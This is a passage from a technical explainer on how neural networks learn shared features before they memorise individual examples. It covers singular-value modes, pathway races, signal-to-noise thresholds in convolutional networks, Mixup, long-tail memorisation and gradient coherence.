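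The analysis divides the relation between inputs and outputs in the training set into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how much the two occur together, added up over the training examples. In mathematical terms, the strengths are the singular values of the input-output correlation matrix. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and u is how much of a mode a network with one hidden layer has learned so far, then

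du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor u on the right comes from the feedback between layers. Learning is slow while u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so a mode twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

Suppose a network has to list the properties of four objects whose inputs have nothing in common. All four objects share one property, two more are each shared by one pair, and each object also has a unique property. The modes of this dataset have strengths of about 2.6, 1.7, 1 and 1. The strongest describes the average object, the next separates the pairs, and the last two separate the objects within each pair. If every mode starts at 0.0001, the network has half learned them at times of about 1.9, 2.8, 4.6 and 4.6.

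A single layer would learn all four modes at the same relative rate, because the inputs are equally unrelated to one another. With a hidden layer, the rates also depend on the outputs that the objects share. Depth therefore creates a preference here that a single layer would not have, as well as strengthening the one that comes from shared inputs.

The formula is exact only for starting weights that keep the modes from interacting, but Saxe and colleagues found that it closely matched simulations that started from small random weights. They also found that a nonlinear network with tanh units followed similar curves on a dataset of 32 items arranged in a hierarchy, but warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

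In this setting, the preference is also temporary. If the hidden layer has enough units and training continues, the network eventually learns every mode in full and computes the same function as a single layer would. The order in which it learns the modes affects the result only if training stops early or the hidden layer is too small for all the modes, in which case the network keeps the strongest ones.

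### Why random labels take longer

In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) used these modes to explain why networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones. They generated data from a simple linear rule plus noise. The rule produces a few strong modes, while the noise produces many weak ones. A network therefore learns the rule first, and its test error falls. Later it starts to fit the noise, and test error rises while training error keeps falling.

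They then replaced the outputs with random numbers of the same variance. The data still contain as much variation to fit, but it is no longer concentrated in a few modes. For example, with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and a single rule of strength 10, randomising the outputs leaves no mode stronger than about 3. The first large drop in training error then takes roughly three times as long to arrive.

Arora and colleagues explained the same slowness by similarities between the inputs. In Lampinen and Ganguli's data the inputs are orthogonal, so those similarities are all zero and a single layer would fit both sets of outputs at the same rate. The delay therefore comes entirely from the extra layer. Both effects could occur in a real network, which has many layers and learns from images that are similar to one another.

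In Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations, nonlinear networks with leaky ReLU units went through the same stages as linear ones but began to overfit earlier. Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that a nonlinear network can fit noise using weights that have already grown for a strong mode, which a linear network cannot do.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related difference between training on true and random labels in three nonlinear networks, including an image classifier and a network for sequences. The weights of the inner layers had low rank when the labels were true, meaning that a few patterns accounted for most of the weights' effect, and much higher rank when the labels were random. This is expected if true labels have a few strong modes and random labels have many weak ones, but it does not establish that the networks learned the modes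 in order of strength.

### The neural race

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extended the analysis to networks in which different tasks use different paths. These networks are linear except for gates that turn parts of the network on or off for each example. With suitable gates, they can compute functions that a linear network cannot, such as exclusive-or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. An ordinary ReLU network trained on exclusive-or from small weights had almost the same learning curve as the gated network.

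The main example has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. In each task, the network takes an item from one input group and must produce the right answer in one output group, so there are M² tasks. The network could fit all the training data either by sending every task through the same hidden layer or by giving each task a separate path.

Let P be the number of tasks that use a given hidden path. For weights of equal size, the middle layer of the path learns at a rate proportional to P, and the layers before and after it learn at a rate proportional to √P. With ten groups on each side, a path used by all 100 tasks learns 100 times as fast as a path used by one task in the middle layer, and ten times as fast in the outer layers. If both kinds of path exist in one network, the shared path removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen call this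 a race between pathways. It is the same contest as the one between shared and private weights, with tasks in place of examples.

Whether the network learns shared or separate paths affects how it handles combinations of groups that never occurred in training. Separate paths provide no answer for them. A shared path converts every input group to a common internal code that every output group can use, so the network can handle a new combination if its input group and output group each appeared in other combinations during training. In simulations with ten groups, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training included about 40% of the combinations. With fewer, the shared solution's speed advantage was too small.

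The same test on images used rotations of the input to create the input groups and permutations of the output to create the output groups. It included 1,600 tasks based on CIFAR10 and 10,000 based on MNIST. Accuracy on the training combinations was always high. With small starting weights, accuracy on the untrained combinations became nearly as good at about 40% here too. Networks with large starting weights failed on the untrained combinations.

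These results depend on several assumptions. The experimenters chose the gates and gave them to the network along with the data, so the network did not have to discover which parts to use for which task. The exact equations also require all the tasks to have compatible modes and the starting weights to keep those modes separate. The image experiments relaxed some of these assumptions by using real data and different transformations, but they kept the gates fixed. *The Neural Race Reduction* shows that gradient descent favours shared paths when they are available, but it does not establish how often an ordinary network provides them.

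### Races between ReLU neurons

In a ReLU network, each neuron's gate is on or off for an example depending on the neuron's own weights, which change during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general description of how two-layer networks learn when their weights start very small. At first all the neurons are dormant, with outputs close to zero. Each dormant neuron turns towards a pattern that correlates with the remaining error and grows at a rate set by the strength of that correlation. The first neuron to grow large enough begins to fit its pattern, and the loss drops sharply. The error that remains then determines how fast the other neurons grow, and the process repeats.

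Under this description, a pattern that reduces the error on many examples has an advantage because it correlates more strongly with the total error. Kunin and colleagues proved that the description becomes exact for linear networks with a separate path for each feature, as the starting weights shrink to zero. The description also matched experiments on several other network designs, but no one has yet proved it in general.

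*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gave the first rigorous proof that two-layer ReLU networks learn in such steps. At each step, one neuron grows from almost nothing and fits every remaining example that activates it and has a label of the matching sign. If the labels all have the same size, a dormant neuron's growth rate is proportional to the square root of the number of such examples, so a neuron that could fit 16 grows twice as fast as one that could fit four. In a test with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the theory predicted.

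Using one neuron for many examples also keeps the weights small. For 100 examples that all have the label 1, a single neuron can fit them with a sum of squared weights of 20, whereas 100 separate neurons would need 200. Town and colleagues proved that the network's final sum of squared weights is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

However, their proof requires orthogonal inputs, which have no features in common. Which examples a neuron can fit together depends on its random starting weights, and nothing it learns from them would help with a new orthogonal input. The theorem confirms that ReLU neurons that fit more examples grow faster, even without gates set in advance. It does not cover data with a shared feature, where the fastest-growing neuron would also learn something that applies to new examples.

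## How common must a feature be before training learns it?

Photographs share features, unlike the orthogonal examples of Town and colleagues. For simplified images and small networks, mathematicians have worked out roughly how common and how strong a shared feature must be for gradient descent to learn it before it memorises the noise in each example.

### A signal patch and a noise patch

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide each input into two patches, like two regions of a photograph. One patch contains the signal, a fixed pattern μ with a plus sign if the label is 1 and a minus sign if it is −1. The other contains random noise ξ, drawn afresh for each example and unrelated to the label. The signal is therefore a feature that all the examples share, and each noise patch is an example-specific feature. The signal-to-noise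 ratio compares their lengths:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal, d is the number of values in a patch, and σ is the typical size of each noise value, so σ√d is roughly the length of a noise patch. If d is larger than the number of examples n, a classifier can fit every training label using only the noise.

The network is a small convolutional one, so it applies the same filters to both patches. A filter is a list of weights, and its response to a patch is the weighted sum of the patch's numbers. The network sets negative responses to zero and raises positive ones to a power q greater than 2. Half of the filters count towards the label 1 and half towards −1. Training starts from small random weights and uses the logistic loss.

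Each gradient step adds some multiple of the signal and of the noise patches to a filter, and nothing else. Cao and colleagues can therefore write any filter w during training as

w = w(0) ± γ μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁ ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙ ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖²

where w(0) is the filter's starting value. The number γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρᵢ measures how far it has memorised example i. As with the shared and private weights in the toy model, many examples add to γ at each step, but only example i changes ρᵢ.

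### The threshold

At first, all the examples push about equally hard. Let g be a filter's response to the signal and h its response to the noise in one training example. The slope of a power q is proportional to the response raised to the power q − 1, so the two responses grow roughly as

dg/dt ∝ ‖μ‖² g^(q−1) and dh/dt ∝ (1/n) ‖ξ‖² h^(q−1)

The factor 1/n is there because only one example contains that noise. Both responses speed up as they grow, like the products of weights in a two-layer network, and each starts at a value proportional to the length of its pattern. Solving the equations gives a time to reach 1 that is proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q for the signal and to n/‖ξ‖^q for the noise. The signal gets there first if

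n × SNR^q > 1

Whichever of the two patterns the model learns first fits the examples and removes the error that would drive it to learn the other. Cao and colleagues proved that this early lead lasts for the rest of training.

When n × SNR^q is above the threshold, the network learns the signal, and the noise coefficients stay about as large as the random starting responses. The training loss can fall to any small value ε, and the test loss is then at most 6ε + exp(−n²). Below the threshold, the training loss falls just as low, but the network memorises the noise and barely learns the signal, so the test loss stays at a constant level. The proofs do not determine the outcome in a narrow band around the threshold.

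If q is 3, a signal one fifth as long as the noise needs about 125 examples, and a signal one tenth as long needs about 1,000. By the rule of frequency times squared size, a linear model would need only 100 examples to get half of its fit from the shorter signal. With 200 examples, the linear model would get two thirds of its fit from that signal, while the cubic network would still memorise the noise. Powers above 2 make the split between signal and noise more uneven and also favour the longer pattern, which here is the noise.

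These numbers illustrate the scaling and ignore constants and logarithmic factors. For q = 3, the theorem also needs each patch to have a dimension d at least of the order of m⁴n⁴, where m is the number of filters for each label. With ten filters per label and 100 examples, that is a trillion numbers per patch.

### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting means fitting the training data perfectly, including its noise, while still predicting well on new data. Cao and colleagues use the term for the side of their threshold where the network predicts well on new data. But their training labels are all correct, and on that side the network memorises almost nothing. A stricter test needs some wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

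In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) use data in which each example's signal patch combines two patterns, a and b. The patch is a + b or −a − b when the true label is 1, and a − b or b − a when it is −1. Neither pattern predicts the label without the other, and every linear classifier has 50% accuracy. They also flip a small fraction p of the labels. The network uses ordinary ReLU units, so a positive response has the same slope however large it is.

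The network fits all the training labels, including the flipped ones. Whether it also predicts well depends on the quantity

n‖μ‖⁴ / (σ⁴d)

If this quantity is above a certain constant, the test error is at most p plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the quantity grows. No classifier can have an error below p, because a fraction p of the test labels are flipped too. If the quantity is below a smaller constant, the error exceeds p by a fixed amount.

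The fourth power comes from how the network responds to a new example. Relative to the fit on a training example, the response to the signal is about n × SNR², as in a linear model. Each of the n memorised noise patches overlaps with the new noise by about 1/√d. These overlaps partly cancel, so their sum is about √(n/d). The signal determines the output if n × SNR² is larger than √(n/d), and squaring both sides gives the condition above.

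With 100 examples, a million numbers per patch, noise of size 1 in each number, and a signal of length 20, the noise patches have a length of about 1,000, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.02. The signal's response is about 0.04 and the disturbance about 0.01. The shared feature accounts for only about 4% of the fit to the training data, yet on a new example it is four times as strong as the leftover noise. A network can therefore generalise well even though most of its training fit is memorisation. By the cubic rule, a network that cubed its responses would be far on the memorising side, because n × SNR³ is 0.0008.

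According to Meng and colleagues, this condition matches the one that Kou and colleagues found in 2023 for ReLU networks on data with a single signal, and the one that earlier work found for linear logistic regression. Learning the harder rule therefore takes no more examples, apart from constant factors. This exact threshold requires the directions a + b and a − b to be well separated. When the angle between them is small, the proofs leave a wider gap between the conditions for success and failure. Meng and colleagues also ran simulations with a small angle and 10% of labels flipped, varying the number of examples, the dimension and the signal strength. Settings with the same value of n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) had about the same test accuracy.

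With enough examples, a network may not fit the noise at all. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied regression on labels that are a linear function of the input plus random errors. While the weights are still tiny, the neurons turn towards a few directions, and with many examples these directions reflect the true function more than the errors. The wide network then behaves like a narrow one. Once the number of examples exceeds the order of d³ log d, where d is the input dimension, training ends near the ordinary least-squares fit without fitting the errors, however many neurons there are. The proof covers only a narrow case, with symmetric inputs that keep away from the boundary between positive and negative outputs, but it shows that a network with enough parameters to memorise its training data may still not do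 so.

### Features that only a few examples share

So far the signal has been present in every example. Shen and colleagues give each example one of several signals, all of length 1, which occur with different frequencies. If feature k occurs in a fraction fₖ of the examples, its growth rate falls in proportion to fₖ, while the noise in each example grows as before. For noise of length ℓ, the network learns the feature before it memorises the examples if

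n × fₖ > ℓ^q

The left side is the number of examples that contain the feature. In the earlier cow example, the noise has a length of about 4.85, so the cutoff is the cube of that, about 114. The right-facing view, with 480 photographs, is well above the cutoff, and the left-facing view, with 20, is well below it, although it nearly matched the noise in the linear model.

Shen and colleagues proved that when one feature is common and the others are all far below the cutoff, the network fits every training example without learning any of the rare features. It then misclassifies close to half of the new examples that contain a rare feature. The theorem covers training only until the network classifies every training example correctly by a clear margin. Longer training might still teach the network the rare features, although Shen and colleagues expect the gradients to be small by then.

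In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues analyse a similar competition between common and rare features until the gradients approach zero. Each label has one common and one rare feature, both of length 1. Each example contains its label's rare feature with probability ρ and its common feature otherwise. Some patches also contain a faint copy of a common feature from a randomly chosen label, and the rest contain noise. The network squares its responses, so each response grows by a fixed percentage per step.

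The percentage is proportional to 1 for a common feature, to ρ for a rare one, and to ‖ξ‖²/n for the noise ξ in a single example, where ρ is the fraction of the n training examples that contain the rare feature. Zou and colleagues set ρ to n^(−3/4) and ‖ξ‖² to √n. With n = 10,000, about ten examples contain a rare feature and ‖ξ‖² is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the rates are 1 for a common feature, 0.001 for a rare one, and 0.01 for the noise.

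| Pattern | Growth rate | Growth by the time the common feature has grown 1,000-fold | Growth by the time the noise has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature | 1 | 1,000-fold | Already learned |
| Noise in one example | 0.01 | 1.07-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Rare feature | 0.001 | 1.007-fold | 2-fold |

Training goes through three phases. The network first learns the common features, which fit nearly all the examples. The examples with rare features still have large errors, and in the second phase the network fits them by memorising their noise, which it learns ten times as fast as the rare features. In the last phase the errors shrink towards zero, and the network's response to the rare features stays near its random starting level.

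A new example with a rare feature has different noise, so the memorised noise does not help. The faint copies of the common features then strongly influence the output, and they point to the wrong label about half the time. Zou and colleagues proved that the test error is at least ρ/2.01. For n = 10,000 this bound is about 0.05%, so overall test accuracy could be almost perfect while the network did no better than guessing on examples with a rare feature.

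In this model, no fixed number of examples is enough for training to learn a rare feature. With 100 million training examples, about 100 would contain such a feature, but the squared length of the noise would rise to 10,000.

### Flipping and mixing photographs

Engineers can help a network learn rare features by changing the optimiser, but they more often change the data. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. If every cow photograph also appears in mirror image, the collection has 500 cows facing each way, and both views are well above the cutoff of 114. Flipping a photograph also moves its speckle to different pixels, so memorising the original's speckle does little to help the network fit the copy.

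Shen and colleagues proved this for transformations that make all features equally common. The network then learns every feature before it memorises the noise, and its test error is close to zero. In their view, augmentation works mainly by changing how much each feature contributes to the gradient, and less by teaching the network a symmetry or enlarging the dataset.

Several of their 2022 experiments support this. In one, they trained ResNet20, an image network, on CIFAR10 training sets of 50,000 images each, some original and the rest altered copies. When at least half were originals, an altered copy raised test accuracy almost as much as a new image would have. No original had more than one copy in these sets, which is hardly enough to teach the network that position does not matter.

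Augmentation can also make a feature harder to learn. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixel values to many cat and dog training pictures, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test pictures had no such row. Shifting only the row, by up to two pixels on each pass through the data, improved test accuracy, even though the row's position still revealed the label. The shifts divided one strong feature into several weaker ones, which the network presumably learned more slowly.

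In a third experiment, each input had 15 pixels, and the signal could be at any of them. A balanced training set had roughly equal numbers of examples for each position. Adding more examples with the signal at one pixel usually did not improve accuracy on balanced test data and sometimes reduced it, unless the noise was very strong. The network was convolutional, so it applied the same filters at different positions, and one might have expected examples of one position to help with the others.

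Flipping an image cannot turn a brown cow into a black one. Mixup, a technique from 2018, blends two training examples number by number, without needing a transformation that turns one into the other. It might take 70% of one example and 30% of the other, and it usually blends their labels in the same proportions.

Mixing lets a common feature drive the growth of a rare one, without making the rare one more common. In the squared network, the gradient from a patch is proportional to the filter's response times the patch. In ordinary training, a patch with a rare feature gets almost no response at first, so the filter hardly changes. A mixed patch may also contain a common feature, to which the filter's response is already growing fast. The gradient then points partly along the rare feature, so the filter learns some of it too. Zou and colleagues proved that with Mixup the rare features become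 strong enough to outweigh the faint misleading copies, and that at some point in training the test error is close to zero.

They tested this on 300 artificial examples, about 30 of which had a rare feature. By the end of training, the network had learned the rare features much better with Mixup than without it. Switching Mixup off halfway through training kept this gain and improved the learning of the common features. In one run on real images from CIFAR10, an 18-layer ResNet also did better when Mixup stopped after 125 of 200 passes through the data than when it continued to the end.

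Zou and colleagues also tested the older explanation that Mixup works by making the network's output change linearly between examples. They blended the images and the labels in different proportions, which removes the reason for the output to change linearly, and Mixup still improved accuracy by about the same amount. This does not prove that rare features explain the improvement on real images, where nobody has labelled which features are rare.

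### When fitting a single example helps

A feature in 20 photographs can at least benefit from augmentation. Many collections also have a long tail of things that occur only once, and judging by the models above, a network will usually memorise these. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner often has to fit such examples to be accurate.

Under the argument's assumptions, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as cows of different breeds seen from different angles, and for many subpopulations the learner cannot predict the label well until it has seen a member. Some subpopulations will have exactly one member in a training set of n examples. Fitting that member lowers the error on new data by about 1/n if its subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, but makes little difference if the member is an oddity that will almost never recur. The learner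 cannot tell which case applies from a single example, so the best policy is to fit all such examples.

Feldman proved that the expected error is at least

optimal error + τ × (expected number of single examples left unfitted)

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one of its members is in the training set. As an illustration, Feldman uses 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that leaves the single examples unfitted does about 7 percentage points worse.

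The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a photograph is the only one of its kind, the learner should fit its label because it is probably right, even though a few such labels will be wrong. But memorising the wrong label for a right-facing cow can only do harm, because the learner can infer the true label from the other 479 photographs.

Feldman defines memorisation by the score that Feldman and Zhang later estimated. This score can be high whether a network learned a rare view or only the speckle, but fitting a single example lowers the error on new data only if the network learned the view. Feldman therefore assumes that a learner's prediction on one member of a subpopulation tends to match its predictions on the others.

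This assumption fails in the models of Cao and Zou when noise dominates, because the network then learns almost nothing of the feature. A linear model would still put 4% of the fit on a view of size 1 when the noise has squared length 24. As the ReLU example showed, that can be enough when the inputs have very many dimensions and memorised noise barely affects outputs on new examples. Feldman proved that the assumption holds for high-dimensional linear classifiers if the subpopulations are sufficiently distinct.

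In 2020, Feldman and Zhang also measured influence to find out whether single training examples help real networks classify new ones. Influence is how much including one training image raises the probability that the network classifies a particular test image correctly. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

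| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the long-tail argument predicts. MNIST had few such pairs, probably because handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

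Feldman and Zhang then trained new networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without the training images in these pairs, at most about 1,000 of the 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the affected test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. The two images in a pair usually looked very similar. The original networks had therefore learned something from single examples that helped them classify similar images, and speckle could not have helped in this way.

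Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and fitting one of these is weak evidence about how a model learns a rare kind of object. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar photographs from different sources.

If accuracy on rare cases depends on fitting single examples, limiting memorisation should lower accuracy. Feldman points to results from 2017 for differentially private training, which restricts how much any one example can affect the model. Private models scored 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on a set of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. Private training also adds random noise, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole gap. Feldman and Zhang expect compressing a model to lower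 accuracy similarly, with the largest losses for under-represented groups.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the long-tail argument on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts the 2022 results as further support for the argument. The survey also warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the proofs apply to more typical datasets.

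*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. For this to work, the model must learn the rare features themselves, because memorising the speckle in a photograph would not help it with new combinations.

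## Do real networks behave this way?

The thresholds in the previous section apply to artificial images whose shared features mathematicians chose. Nobody has a list of the shared features in real photographs, so experimenters look for the effects that such features should have. For example, if many images push a network's weights in the same direction, training should fit those images early from almost any random start, and take longer to fit images that have little in common with the rest.

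### A consistent order

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, looked for such an order in networks trained on handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network 100 times, each time with new random weights and the digits reshuffled, and stopped after one epoch (a single pass through the training data). They then counted how many runs got each of 1,000 examples wrong.

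The networks classified many digits correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. When Arpit and colleagues replaced the digits with random noise, this consistency disappeared. The number of runs in which each example was classified correctly then varied only about as much as it would if every example had the same chance of being right in each run. With real digits and random labels, the number varied somewhat more, perhaps because some similar digits got the same random label by chance and so still shared a pattern.

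They also estimated how much a small change to one training image would affect the loss later in training. With real digits, only some images had a large effect, while with random data nearly all did. Shared and private weights in the toy model differ in the same way.

Adding training examples increased the time the network needed to fit them all, and the increase was much greater when many of the images were noise. The network has to memorise each extra noise image, whereas an extra real digit mostly repeats what it can learn from the other digits.

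In a further experiment, they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

### How many examples does one example help?

The order of learning is indirect evidence, because it does not show whether the gradients of different examples agree. Chatterjee and Zielinski defined a measure of coherence that does. A small step along the average gradient g lowers the training loss by about η‖g‖², where η is the step size. Now imagine that each example had its own copy of the network and could take its own step. The loss on example i would fall by about η‖gᵢ‖². Ordinary training cannot beat the average of these falls, because all the examples have to share one step. Coherence is the actual fall as a fraction of this ideal one:

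α = ‖g‖² / (average of ‖gᵢ‖²)

It equals 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they cancel completely, as they do when training has converged.

Multiplying α by the number of examples m turns it into a count. A small step along gᵢ lowers the loss on example j in proportion to gᵢ · gⱼ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The squared length of the average gradient is the mean of gᵢ · gⱼ over all pairs, including each example paired with itself. Therefore

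mα = (average effect of one example's gradient on all m losses, added up) / (average effect on its own loss)

mα is the number of examples that a gradient step for one example helps on average, counting itself. It is 1 if the gradients are orthogonal, because the step leaves the loss on every other example unchanged, and m if they are identical, because the step helps every example equally.

In the toy data, each example's gradient has two entries of size r, so its squared length is 2r². The average gradient has four entries of r/4 and one of r, so its squared length is r²/4 + r² = 1.25r². Coherence is therefore 1.25/2 = 0.625, and multiplying by four examples gives 2.5. A step along one example's gradient helps each of the other three half as much as it helps that example, because the shared feature contributes half of the gradient's squared length.

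The same calculation works for any number of examples. If the shared part makes up a fraction f of the squared length of each gradient, and the private parts are orthogonal, then

mα = 1 + (m − 1)f

### Photographs and random pixels

In 2022 Chatterjee and Zielinski measured this count while training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet. They also trained it on a version of ImageNet with every image replaced by random pixels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisers. Both networks reached almost perfect training accuracy, but only the one trained on photographs did better than chance on new images.

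The count comes from a sample of 50,000 training examples. On photographs, it started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few epochs, and stayed around 20 while most of the loss disappeared. It then returned to about 1. On random pixels, it followed a similar curve but usually stayed below 5.

By the formula above, helping 40 examples out of 50,000 corresponds to a shared part that makes up only 0.08% of the squared length of a single gradient. Averaging keeps the shared part whole but divides the squared length of the private parts by 50,000, so the shared part makes up about 97% of the squared length of the average gradient. Real gradients do not divide so neatly into one shared part and one private part, but the calculation shows how a very small agreement between examples can determine most of a training step.

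The count depends on sample size. A sample of 100,000 gave roughly twice the count for most of training, so only counts from samples of equal size are comparable. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics of the whole batch, so a single example has no gradient of its own. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore had to estimate the count from the coherence of batch gradients. On a network without batch normalisation, this method gave almost the same values as direct measurement.

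Training itself partly explains why the count rises and falls. As a network fits an example, that example's gradient shrinks towards zero. If nine tenths of the examples have no gradient left, α is a tenth of what it is among the remaining examples. The rise is harder to explain, but the two-layer toy model shows one way it can happen. Its count climbs from 2.5 towards 4 because the shared weights grow faster and come to dominate the gradient. In the first few steps of training one network, each example helped thousands of others even on random data, probably because all of them were correcting the same poor starting weights.

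### An exception and its explanation

AlexNet, an older image network with fewer layers, gave a different result. Its count also reached about 40 on random pixels, although the network learned nothing that carried over to new images. The peak on photographs was more than twice as high and came much earlier in training, but a count of 40 on random pixels seems to contradict the theory.

Chatterjee and Zielinski then measured each layer separately. In the first layer, the count on random pixels was about 1, so each image was pushing the weights in its own direction. On photographs, it was much higher. In the upper layers, the counts were high for both. The coherence of the whole network is an average over its layers, weighted towards those with larger gradients, so a few coherent layers can keep the average high even when another layer memorises.

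Their toy network with a memorising neuron shows why upper layers can be coherent on random data. If the shared feature is missing, the input weights have a count of 1, but the output weights have a count of 4 because all four examples still push them the same way. Once a lower layer has memorised the examples, the layers above can treat them alike.

This explanation came after the measurement, and it means that a high count, whether for the whole network or for an upper layer, does not show that the network will generalise. Chatterjee and Zielinski regard finding a measure that accounts for the network's structure as an open problem. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) compares each example's gradient with the network's current weights instead of with other gradients. In its experiments, this alignment tracked generalisation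 during training and accurately predicted when to stop.

### A bound that is too loose

Chatterjee and Zielinski also proved an upper bound on the generalisation gap, here the expected difference between the loss on new examples and the loss on training examples. The proof compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. Whenever a step uses that example, the runs move apart by an amount that depends on how much the gradients of two examples typically differ. Later steps can widen the distance. The bound is therefore lower with more training examples, fewer or smaller steps, and higher coherence. Coherence matters most early in training because more steps remain that can widen the distance.

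In practice, the bound is too loose to predict anything. Coherence affects it through the factor √(2(1 − α)), which changes noticeably only when α is fairly close to 1. In a sample of 50,000, a count of 40 gives an α of 0.0008, and a count of 5 gives 0.0001. The factor is less than 0.04% smaller for the higher count, so it barely distinguishes photographs from random pixels. The bound also contains worst-case constants and a product that can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

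A network can generalise well without high coherence. Its generalisation gap can also be small because the training set is very large or because the network trained only briefly.

### Correct labels before wrong ones

In the measurements so far, coherence and generalisation tend to occur together. To test whether one causes the other, experimenters have to change the coherence and see whether generalisation changes. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) did this by randomising a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the labels in MNIST while keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. Giving two digits unrelated labels should make their gradients agree less, whatever makes the digits similar to a network.

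The theory predicts that training slows down as the share of random labels rises. It also predicts that the network fits the correctly labelled digits faster than the mislabelled ones, and that this advantage shrinks as the number of correctly labelled digits falls. All three predictions held, although the network eventually fitted every label.

Chatterjee also estimated which examples were responsible for the fall in the loss at each step, using the gradients of 400 examples with respect to 600 of the weights. With a quarter or half of the labels randomised, the correctly labelled examples contributed more at first, and the mislabelled ones contributed more after the network had fitted the others. This crossover disappeared when Chatterjee shuffled which examples counted as mislabelled. With three quarters of the labels randomised, there was no crossover even without shuffling, probably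 because so many examples were mislabelled. Comparing the contributions per example over the first ten steps gave only moderate evidence of a difference between the two groups.

These experiments used small networks and an easy dataset. *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions* (Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee, 2020) repeated the label test on ImageNet with three larger networks, ResNet-18, Inception-V3 and VGG-13, and found the same pattern. Chatterjee and Zielinski later gave half of the images random labels and confirmed that, in ResNet-50, correctly labelled images had more coherent gradients than mislabelled ones.

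Surprisingly, the network also took longer to fit the mislabelled images on ImageNet as the share of random labels rose. Zielinski and colleagues suspected that it had been using features from the correctly labelled images to memorise the others, and that it now had fewer of these features to use. They tested this by training a ResNet-18 on completely random labels, starting from weights that already fitted the true labels. It reached 90% training accuracy in 62 epochs, compared with 81 from a random start. Shared features can therefore make memorising easier, presumably because they help a network tell images apart.

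The claim that networks learn correct labels first also needs some qualification. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) found that networks learn easy and difficult examples at the same time, but the difficult ones more slowly. Examples with random labels behaved like extremely difficult ones. In the toy model, too, all the weights start growing at the first step and differ only in speed.

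### Removing the pushes of single examples

Another way to test the cause is to keep the data the same and change how gradient descent combines the examples' gradients. If networks memorise through parts of the gradient that come from only one or a few examples, removing those parts should prevent memorisation but still let the network learn shared features.

The toy data show how this could work. If each weight moves by the median of the four pushes instead of their average, the shared weight still moves by r. Each private weight stays where it is, because only one example pushes it and the median is therefore zero. Gradient descent with medians would raise the shared weight to 1 and leave every private weight at zero.

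Chatterjee tried a milder version on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. For each weight, this method sorts the gradients of the 100 examples in a batch and moves the c highest and c lowest values to cutoffs near the remaining ones. Statisticians call this winsorising. The values of c ranged from 0, which is ordinary training, to 8.

Overfitting decreased as c rose. With two or more values clipped at each end, training accuracy did not exceed the share of correct labels, as one would expect if the network was no longer memorising the wrong ones. Clipping also slowed training on random labels much more than on true labels. But with heavy clipping, training accuracy eventually fell, partly because a clipped step may no longer reduce the training loss.

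Networks hardly overfit MNIST when the labels are correct, so clipping made a visible difference there only with random labels. Zielinski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where clipping reduced overfitting even with correct labels.

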